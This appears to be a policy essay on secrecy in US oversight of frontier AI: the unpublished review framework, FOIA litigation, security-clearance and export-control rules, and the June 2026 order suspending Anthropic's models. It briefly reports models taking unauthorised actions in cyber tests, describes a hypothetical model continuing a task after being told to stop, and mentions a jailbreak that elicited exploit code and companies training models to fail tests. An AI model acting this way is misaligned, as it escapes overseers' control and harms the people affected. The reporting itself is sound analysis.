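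CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline, but would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it. The order had classified the benchmark but not the framework, and policymakers and other observers had expected to see details. A White House official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The remark suggests that the administration was then keeping the framework private by choice.

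The next day, officials went through the framework with a group of companies. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Google also attended. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier commented on a draft, but Semafor reported that they had not seen the final details before the meeting.

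People briefed on the meetings described some of the contents to reporters. The framework covers closed models (whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it does not clearly define either condition. During the government's review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release rather than early versions. It was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner.

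The limits on access may apply to the developer's own staff. Nolan (2026) reads them that way in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* and notes that earlier proposals for governing AI have often neglected companies' internal use of unreleased models. If she is right, the framework contains a safety measure that might interest Beijing a good deal, but an American diplomat could not easily cite it while the text remained secret.

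Officials also told the companies that they might extend the framework to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports two defences of the secrecy: that national security required it and that the document was still evolving. The fact that a document is evolving is a better reason to label it provisional than to hide it, since agencies regularly publish drafts for comment, as CAISSI itself did in November.

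### The lawsuit and the redacted pages

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the framework. The Act lets anyone request federal records, but agencies can withhold records that fall under any of nine exemptions. The group also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on. It asked the same questions about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities the government had launched in July with a two-page press release.

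By September 1 no agency had produced a record, and two had not acknowledged the request (El-Mallawany, 2026, *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*). Protect Democracy sued that day and, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, asked for a court order to release the non-classified material by the end of the month. The lawsuit therefore did not depend on the release of the classified benchmark. El-Mallawany, a lawyer for the group, told the court that the White House had reportedly acknowledged that the framework was not classified.

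In mid-September the Office of Science and Technology Policy released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. The researcher and AI critic Gary Marcus posted some of them online. They showed that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions, but little else. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) does not give the legal grounds for the redactions.

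The government did give its grounds for withholding a second set of records. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote on behalf of the four defendants that it was withholding all 30 records it had found (60 pages) and could not release even part of any of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter.

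| Withheld record | Length and date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages, July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 pages, May 24 | 5 |
| Messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 28 records totalling 46 pages, June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information, which the government says includes the names of the trusted partners because they come from companies' private customer lists. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the President.

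Withholding the framework under Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the White House's remark in August, because the exemption covers only information properly classified under an executive order. Officials may have classified the framework after August. Executive Order 13526 lets them classify a document even after someone has requested it, but they must decide document by document, and a senior agency official must direct the decision or take part in it. Alternatively, the framework may repeat something from the classified benchmark, such as the threshold, and only that part may be classified. The agency would then normally black out the classified lines and release the rest, unless another exemption covers that too.

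The letter warns of "grave damage" to national security, but that phrase does not match the test for any of the three classification levels, so the wording does not settle the matter.

Exemption 5 is also open to challenge. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request for the framework. He told Mitchell that the agencies involved have no executive privilege and that final decisions like this are "textbook public records". American courts have generally held that agencies may not use the protection for internal deliberations to hide a policy they are applying. But the presidential communications privilege is broader and can cover a final document. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by November 6.

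The result could affect diplomacy as well as public access. If the government is right about Exemption 1, American officials need foreign disclosure authority before they can show China the classified parts of the framework. The White House could publish the framework now, and China could read it, if the August remark was accurate and nothing has changed.

### What still came out in the autumn

In autumn 2026 CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On November 8 the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead officials to alter or tone down findings.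 Others think closer ties to the President could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

The statement that CAISSI has stopped publishing research is too broad. In October the centre and the data company Scale AI brought out DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. October also brought a set of practices for handling AI incidents. On November 24, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), CAISSI asked for public comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra help that a person gets from an AI system. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the President's preferred term for AI.)

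The government was therefore still publishing methods after it had stopped publishing CAISSI's assessments of particular models, although some results did come out with DualChem. Scale, a private company, ran about 30 leading models on the DualChem questions. They were generally about 50 per cent accurate, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Most of the time, the models answered even when they had identified that a question might be dangerous. Because Scale ran the tests and presented the results, they are not a government judgement on whether a particular model is safe to release.

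Other governments also publish findings about American models, which makes those findings available to China even when Washington stays silent. In August Nolan reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had disclosed 19 unauthorised actions that two models took against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

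An American official could safely discuss the published methods with Chinese experts. The two sides could go through the November draft and compare how they measure uplift, much as Singer proposes. But the American could not use the draft to show that a particular American model was safe, which may be what the Chinese side most wants to know.

### Should the benchmark be secret?

There are two good arguments for keeping at least part of a cyber benchmark secret. The first is that publishing a test can put its questions and answers into a model's training data. The model can then score well by recalling them, without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Max Fenkell, who runs policy and government relations at Scale, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests and that DualChem's data is therefore "held out", or kept away from the models. NIST seems to have had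 a similar aim in July, when it announced an evaluation platform that would use exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The second argument is that, if a test can bring government scrutiny, a company that knew the exact tasks might be tempted to train its model to fail them and so stay below the threshold.

The second argument for secrecy is that publishing a good cyber benchmark would help hackers, because it contains working attacks on realistic targets. Hackers would also learn which attacks the government had not thought of. Hickok, who opposes much of the order, accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Publishing detailed results carries some of the same risk, because a criminal could use them to find the best model for breaking into a certain kind of system.

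Neither argument justifies keeping everything secret. Overfitting is a reason to hide the questions, but a tester can still publish the scores, as Scale did with DualChem. The danger from attackers is a reason to hide detailed scores too, but a much weaker reason to hide a bare statement that a model has crossed the threshold. Thieves might learn from such a statement which model is worth stealing, though developers sometimes reveal that themselves. Anthropic did so when it held Mythos back from general release and let selected organisations use it to look for security flaws.

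The arguments for secrecy are weakest for the framework. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Knowing that a review lasts up to 30 days, or which officials take part, does not help anybody cheat on a test or break into a power station. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Companies outside the briefings would also find it hard to volunteer, because they have not seen the scheme's terms.

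Hickok mainly objects that secrecy makes the government's decisions impossible to check. Outsiders cannot tell how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently across companies. Even a model's developers may not learn its score if they lack security clearances. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress. By contrast, she writes, regulators of medicines and vehicles work with some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or independent experts can eventually review.

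Jake Taylor, CAISI's founding director, goes further than Chilson. According to El-Mallawany, Taylor argues that the government should create public, standard tools for testing AI because the value of trusted, independent standards outweighs any risk from disclosing them. This is persuasive for tests of whether a safeguard works, which many developers and customers need to repeat, but less so for a collection of unpatched software flaws, which people could exploit as soon as they read it.

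A secret benchmark does little to reassure other countries. Hickok expects very few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. China has more reason for doubt than most, since the NSA spies on it. If American diplomats told Beijing that a new model had scored below the threshold, Chinese officials would not know what the threshold was or what the test had involved. They would have to trust an agency that has an incentive to understate what American cyber tools can do.

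## What do industrial security rules stop a cleared AI company from disclosing?

China would depend less on the NSA's word about American models if the developers published enough about them. Several leading developers now supply the US military, but industrial security rules still leave a cleared company largely free to describe its commercial products. The rules protect classified information and information about a classified contract.

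### The AI companies on classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to deploy AI from eight companies on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Oracle was added a few hours after the other seven, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI, the developer of Grok. Amazon Web Services and Oracle are better known for cloud computing than for models. Reflection had not publicly released a model by July, when Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the Pentagon about the agreements.

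Some of these companies had started earlier. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI awards to develop AI for national security missions, according to Albon's *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). The department was already using OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools before the May agreements, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026).

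The May list omits Anthropic, although the military had used its Claude models on classified systems. In February 2026 the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported in September that the department was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on September 25. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* found no ruling on the request by the end of the month. If the Pentagon kept to its schedule, Claude has left the classified networks, and the eight companies named in May are the known suppliers.

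An agreement to deploy a model does not give the company a security clearance. If the military ran a copy on its own computers and the developer's staff had no access to it, the developer might not need access to classified information. In practice, somebody has to install, adjust and repair the system, and that person will usually need a clearance.

### How a company and its staff get cleared

The National Industrial Security Program protects classified information held by American companies. eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, contains its rules. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency runs the programme for the Pentagon and for many civilian agencies.

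A company becomes a cleared contractor when the government grants it a *facility clearance* for secrets up to a certain level. An agency that needs the work done, or another cleared contractor, has to sponsor the company, which cannot apply for itself. The company must exist under American law, be located in the United States and have a record of honest dealing. Its top executive, its security officer and the official who watches for insider threats all need personal clearances. The company needs separate approval to store secrets on its own premises. It may not use its clearance in advertising, so outsiders often have to guess which AI developers have one, though they can look for clues in job advertisements, which may still say that a clearance is required.

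The government also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence, which includes any power a foreign interest has, even if unused, to direct the company's management in a way that could expose secrets or harm classified work. The remedy depends on the size of the stake. If a Gulf investment fund owned a few per cent of an AI developer and had no right to a board seat, a board resolution excluding the fund from classified matters might be enough. If the fund had a right to a seat, the board would also need an outside director who was a cleared US citizen. A foreign owner with outright control may have to transfer its voting rights to cleared US citizens. These rules concern power over the company, so a developer should not breach them merely by comparing test methods with a Chinese laboratory.

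Before employees can see classified information, they need a favourable eligibility decision from the government, a need to know, and a signed nondisclosure agreement. The company may request clearances only for the people its contracts require and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. Foreign citizens can get limited access in rare cases, if they have an unusual skill that the contract urgently needs. That access never extends to Top Secret information, or to anything the United States has not approved for release to their country. An AI developer with an international staff will therefore have a cleared minority who cannot tell most of their colleagues what they have seen.

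A cleared company must also report possible espionage or sabotage to the FBI, and lost secrets, changes of ownership and suspicious contacts with cleared staff to its security agency. Cleared employees have to report foreign travel, though a cleared researcher could still attend a safety conference in Shanghai. If a Chinese official there pressed her about her military work, the company would have to report that too. The rules do not forbid such conversations, but they give a cautious employer a reason to send someone else.

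None of these duties requires a company to tell the government what its models can do. The reporting is meant to protect secrets, so it does not give officials the information about dangerous capabilities that Barnett wants developers to provide. The closest thing to an exception is that a cleared defence contractor must immediately report any cyber incident on its classified systems, describe the technique used and supply a sample of any malicious software it has isolated. The definition of an incident is broad enough to include an attack by an AI agent.

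### One contract, from the paperwork to a breach

Suppose an intelligence unit hires a developer to run its model on a Secret network to sort reports about foreign shipyards. The contract comes with a *contract security classification specification*, usually DD Form 254, which identifies the information that needs protection and may refer the company to a security classification guide. Under that guidance, the unit's use of a commercial model might be unclassified, while the shipyards it asks about and the model's error rate on them are Secret. The agency makes the final decision, but the company can help draft the specification if the security agency allows it, and can suggest changes later.

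The engineers then sign Standard Form 312, the government's nondisclosure agreement. A Defense Department pamphlet hosted by The Black Vault describes it as a contract between the employee and the government, in which the employee agrees never to disclose classified information to an unauthorised person. Because the promise is personal, an engineer who leaves for another AI company is still bound by it.

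The company may not give the Secret error rate to a foreign person unless the contract provides for it and the responsible agency agrees in writing. It also needs permission from the agency that controls the information before giving the figure to another federal agency or to lawyers hired to represent the company in court. If its engineers found that the model was inventing shipyards, the company could not send the classified details to CAISI without that permission. A finding may therefore stay within one part of the American government well before anyone considers telling China.

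Unclassified information about the contract has some protection as well. According to eCFR, a contractor must get approval before publishing unclassified information about a classified contract, including in sales brochures and reports to shareholders. It can announce a few things without asking, unless the agency has specifically forbidden it:

- that it has won the contract, and the subject in general terms
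- the type of contract and, in most cases, its total value
- whether it will hire or dismiss staff
- anything the government has already approved for release

A standard Pentagon contract clause, DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), bars a contractor from releasing even unclassified information about the contract, or any related programme, to anyone outside its organisation without written approval. This covers a private conversation with a Chinese scientist as well as a press release. The clause exempts information that is already public and some projects that the Pentagon has agreed to treat as fundamental research. According to FindLaw's *Disclosure of information*, the company must say what it wants to release, where and why, at least 10 business days beforehand, and must impose similar terms on its subcontractors.

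The clause does not automatically apply to every defence deal. The Pentagon often buys experimental technology through more flexible agreements with negotiated terms, though some of these include the clause. *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement*, from the established defence contractor Textron Systems, contains an adapted version.

Suppose an engineer mentions the Secret error rate in a conference talk. The company has to investigate and report the loss, including who was responsible and how it disciplined them. The engineer could lose her clearance and, in a serious case, face prosecution. The government can suspend the company's eligibility for new classified contracts, or revoke its clearance and demand all its classified material back. If she had revealed only an unclassified detail, such as the unit's staffing plan for the project, the company would have broken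 its contract but probably not any secrecy law.

The restrictions continue after the contract ends. The company must then return the government's material, though it can ordinarily keep copies for two years under the same security terms. Even if the agency later declassified the error rate, the company would need approval to publish it.

### What the company can publish anyway

As under the executive order, officials can classify a contractor's independent work only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. Part 117 also requires the work to incorporate classified information the contractor had already received. If a developer tests its commercial model with its own questions, without drawing on classified information, that work should meet neither condition.

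The table applies these rules to the shipyard contract. The contract's own terms could change some of the answers.

| Information | Can the company publish it? |
|---|---|
| The model's error rate on the Secret network | No, because the guidance classifies it |
| Changes made to the model for the intelligence unit | Only with approval, and not if the guidance classifies them |
| The existence and general subject of the contract | Usually yes |
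| The commercial model's scores on the company's own tests | Yes |
| A safety report on the commercial model | Yes, if it leaves out information from the contract |
| A fault seen first on the Secret network and later in the commercial model | Uncertain |

An AI company that measured how much time its tools saved on a classified military network could not release the figures without the customer's agreement. For civilian work, by contrast, Anthropic has published results from a four-week pilot in Utah, where 71 per cent of the 34 state developers who took part said they had saved at least 20 hours, according to Business Today. Nobody has independently verified those figures, but outsiders can at least question them.

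### When the same model and staff serve both

The last row of the table is the hardest because military and public users increasingly share the same products. In August the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to a department-wide AI portal that already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Officials have also begun deploying frontier models tuned for military use, which differ more from the public products. But a tuned model usually starts as a copy of a general one and can inherit its faults.

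A cleared engineer might see the shipyard model continue a task after an analyst has told it to stop. The commercial version might do the same, so the company's uncleared safety team would want to know. If the incident is classified, she cannot describe it to them. She could suggest that they test whether the commercial model obeys instructions to stop, since that is an obvious test. But if she designs the test around details of the secret task, the test may incorporate classified information.

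The position is not much clearer if the incident is unclassified. An employee who knows about it can tell her colleagues, because the standard clause restricts release only outside the organisation. Before publishing, the company has to decide whether the information is about its product or about the contract. If the safety team reproduced the fault on the commercial model with its own method, that finding looks like information about the product. The company can probably publish it without saying that the fault first appeared in military use, which is information about the contract. A cautious lawyer might still prefer to send both for review.

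Keeping the two groups of staff apart would protect the company's freedom to publish, but it would also keep useful warnings from the people best placed to act on them. OpenAI has chosen to connect the groups to some extent. In a February 2026 post about its Pentagon agreement, it said that cleared engineers would help the government and that cleared safety researchers would be involved too. These researchers can notice problems that nobody else at the company would see, but they have to keep track of where each idea came from.

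Part 117 lets an agency and a contractor agree in advance that the company may release certain kinds of information without asking each time. Their contract could let the company disclose faults that also occur in the commercial model, while protecting the customer's identity, the task and the data. This would remove much of the doubt about what the company may disclose, and the company would find it much easier to negotiate before signing than after an embarrassing fault.

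### What is public about the AI contracts

It is hard to know whether any of the eight companies has such a term. Warren complained that the Pentagon had released almost nothing about the May agreements except that they allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She requested the full text and an answer on whether all eight companies had accepted the same language, both by July 20. Most of her questions concerned surveillance, autonomous weapons and testing, and she did not ask what the companies may say publicly about faults in their models.

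Some contract language has become public in other ways. OpenAI's February post, *Our agreement with the Department of War*, quoted terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Warren asked whether the May agreement had kept the same wording. In September, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described Pentagon contract records for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which the Intercept had sued to obtain. These are the four companies that won the 2025 awards, so the records do not establish what all eight accepted in May 2026. For those agreements, the general security rules and the standard release clause remain the best public guide to what the companies may disclose.

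### Have the companies gone quiet?

Clearance has not stopped AI companies from publishing safety information after taking on military work. In August 2025, soon after the Pentagon awards, OpenAI published a detailed safety report on GPT-5, which it was treating as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. In November 2025 Anthropic, then a Pentagon supplier, published an account of hackers using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and blamed the attacks on a group backed by the Chinese state. Together, the two documents gave Beijing access to two of the six kinds of information that rival governments might exchange: the result of a dangerous-capability test and a serious incident.

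Anthropic also argued with its military customer in public. It explained which restrictions it would not give up and went to court over the consequences. It lost its place on the classified networks but could still speak publicly. OpenAI's February post shows that a supplier on good terms with the Pentagon can discuss its contract too.

These examples all concern commercial products or contract terms, so they reveal very little about how the models behave on classified networks. In May the Pentagon announced that more than 1.3 million of its staff had used its AI tools in five months, writing tens of millions of prompts. Outsiders cannot tell from these figures how often the models were wrong. They also cannot count the findings that a company left out of a public safety report because an employee first noticed them while working on a classified system.

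Fear of losing business could keep a company quiet about things the security rules allow it to say. Anthropic claims that its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in missed business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. In August a federal court in California struck down a related action against the company as unlawful retaliation, but the appeals court in Washington rejected the retaliation argument by two votes to one when it upheld the Pentagon's designation. Whatever the government's motives, other suppliers have seen how expensive a dispute with the department can be. An executive who wants the next contract may hesitate to publish an embarrassing fault, even if it is unclassified and the company is legally free to release it.

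## What can block release when the information is not classified?

The main restraints on releasing unclassified information are the marking system for controlled unclassified information (CUI), export controls, the Trade Secrets Act, the business exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, and nondisclosure agreements. A company that gives a foreigner unclassified technical details may break the law as well as risk its next contract. An official may commit a crime by repeating what a company told the government in confidence. These restraints bind different people, so one may still block a release that another permits.

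### Controlled unclassified information

President Obama created the Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) category in November 2010 to replace the labels that each agency had invented for sensitive unclassified papers. His Executive Order 13556 (Federal Register, 2010) describes the old arrangement as an "inefficient, confusing patchwork" of policies that agencies often hid from the public. The order is still in force, and ISOO (2026) revised the guidance on it in September.

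Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that the government creates or holds, or that others create or hold on its behalf, according to Mondaq's *New ISOO Guidance Directs Federal Agencies To Provide More CUI Guidance*. It does not cover research that a company does for itself and keeps in its own systems. A CUI marking must rest on an existing rule, so it is often a sign that another restraint also applies. Mondaq's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding And Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) gives export-controlled technical data as a common example, and confidential business information is another.

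An official may share ordinary controlled unclassified information (CUI) outside the government if doing so serves a lawful government purpose and no law forbids it. The agency that designated the information can restrict this sharing with a dissemination marking. NOFORN bars release to any foreign government, organisation or citizen. REL TO allows release only to the countries listed after it. Officials at another agency who receive a document marked NOFORN may not remove the marking themselves and must ask the agency that applied it.

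The rules bind federal staff directly and contractors through their contracts. Defence contractors have had to protect CUI for nearly a decade. In June 2026 the government proposed similar terms for civilian contractors, including a duty to report CUI incidents within 72 hours, with an exception for off-the-shelf commercial products. The proposed rules were close to completion in October, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026).

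Only the designating agency can end the control, a step the regulation calls decontrol. The September guidance tells agencies to give all CUI a specific decontrol date or event. Under the CUI regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, decontrol ends the special handling but does not authorise public release, so someone still has to approve release separately.

### When telling a foreigner counts as an export

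Two sets of American export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. The State Department runs one of them, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which control technical data about military items, such as the information needed to design, build or repair them. If a developer adapted a model to steer a missile, the developer's engineering notes could fall under these rules. The department's policy is to refuse licences for exports to China.

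The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian technology with possible military uses. The regulations control "technology", meaning information required to develop, produce or use a product. Under either set of rules, a person can export something without sending it abroad. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a *deemed export*. This does not apply if the colleague is a citizen or permanent resident of the United States.

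Both sets of rules bind companies, universities and individuals, and the department in charge can lift the restriction by granting a licence. Both also exempt some exports that government agencies make on official business, so they restrict an AI developer more than a diplomat.

Much of what rival governments might want to know is not technology in this sense. Nobody can learn how to build a model from the total computing power behind it or from the address of a data centre. A detailed description of a safeguard or an attack method is more likely to count as technology. The commercial rules generally exclude information that is already public, so a developer that publishes its test method can then discuss the published version with a Chinese laboratory.

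The export-control status of AI models has changed repeatedly. In January 2025, the Biden administration created an export classification for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) believed that no existing model met that threshold. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the classification on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Between the announcement and the removal, the Commerce Department restricted two models by letter.

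### The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of organisations that used it to defend computer networks.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, about two of its models. The letter required a licence before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, even inside the United States. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points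 and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), citing a customer's lawsuit, puts the deadline for compliance at 90 minutes. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had used one to make the model find software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. The administration believed Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns,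 according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Access came back in stages:

- **June 26.** A second letter from Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos, but only for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable stayed under the original order, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.
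- **June 30.** A third letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, ended the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after it began. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them.
- **July 1.** Anthropic restored Fable worldwide. It had already restored Mythos for a set of American organisations, and was still working with the government on access for others.

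By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

### Was access to the models really an export?

The first letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS sends such notices privately and has used similar letters fairly often to restrict sales of chip equipment to China, as Just Security notes. The order never appeared in the Federal Register, according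 to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

Applying these powers to an AI service was new. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Fable's users receive answers to their questions but never see the weights or the code. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. And a provision aimed at the intelligence services of particular countries is an odd basis for cutting off ordinary users in countries like Canada.

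Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defence of the order, that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. This defence looks weak for ordinary users, because the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs even though programmers can work backwards from them to something like their source code. The government's case is stronger for foreign engineers at Anthropic who handle the weights directly, because the weights are the technology itself. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more sympathetic to the government, finding its legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

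Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick for the evidence on June 18, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order (The Next Web, 2026). The department withdrew the restrictions a week later, leaving the court much less reason to decide the question.

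The department did not have to meet any of the four conditions for classification. It did not own the models, and one of them was already in public use. Yet its letter took effect immediately and excluded foreign staff who had worked on the models the day before. The restriction was much easier to end than classification usually is.

But the licence requirement applied to the models, not to facts about them. Anthropic publicly described the order and the alleged jailbreak the same evening, and later published the results of its own tests. A Chinese official could therefore read about the flaw even though Chinese citizens could not use the model. Private technical talks would be riskier for a developer, because BIS views AI models as controlled technology and has not said how far that view extends. A cautious company might ask for a licence before explaining an unpublished safeguard to a Chinese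 laboratory.

The November rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China, even if the centre is in a third country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules. The new requirement applies to chips and related items, so it does not stop anyone from telling China where a data centre is.

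### Secrets that companies give to officials

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information that they learned through their work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must lose their jobs. The Act covers information about a company's processes and operations, not just secret formulas. This clearly includes a training method, and may include an unannounced model or an internal account of an accident.

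The Trade Secrets Act does not stop a company from disclosing its own secrets, and the company can agree to let officials disclose them. Congress can also authorise disclosure by statute, or allow an agency to authorise it by regulation. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that an ordinary internal agency rule is not enough. It is less clear whether a President's decision to inform a foreign government would count as authorisation.

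Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act gives companies related protection against public requests for records. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. An agency ordinarily has to notify the company and let it object before releasing such material. If the agency rejects the objection, the company can sue to block the release.

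Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold information but does not forbid release. The Trade Secrets Act usually forbids it, since it covers most of the same material. Exemption 4 protects information the government obtained from someone else, so it is a weaker reason for withholding a score that CAISI measured itself, unless the score reveals something the developer supplied.

Foreigners may request records under the Freedom of Information Act, and a foreign embassy can send a request to the Commerce Department. But the Act bars intelligence agencies such as the NSA from giving records to foreign governments or their representatives. These rules don't govern what an American diplomat may say in a meeting, which the Trade Secrets Act limits more directly.

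### Promises in testing agreements

Before letting the government test a model, developers can ask for further protection through a nondisclosure agreement. It can cover information that may not be a trade secret, such as the date of a test or the fact that it took place. The agreement binds the agency and the company that signed it, and either can release the other from its promise. The confidentiality terms in Executive Order 14409 allow for such agreements. However, if no exemption to the Freedom of Information Act applies, the agency must release a requested record regardless of what it promised.

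The legal form of the agreement can also block release. Federal laboratories, including NIST's, often use *cooperative research and development agreements*. The law governing them forbids the laboratory to disclose a partner's confidential business information. It also lets the laboratory keep results from the joint work confidential for up to five years, if they would have been confidential had the partner supplied them. If CAISI tested a model under such an agreement, even its own unclassified findings could stay private until long after the model was obsolete.

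Officials are likely to receive more information on these terms. In June Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and its reports on hackers before it publishes them. The published commitments do not cover what officials may tell other countries. Developers and agencies could settle that before an incident, when a company's lawyers would have much less reason to refuse. They could agree, for example, that the government may warn any foreign state about an attack in progress.

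### Why declassification may not be enough

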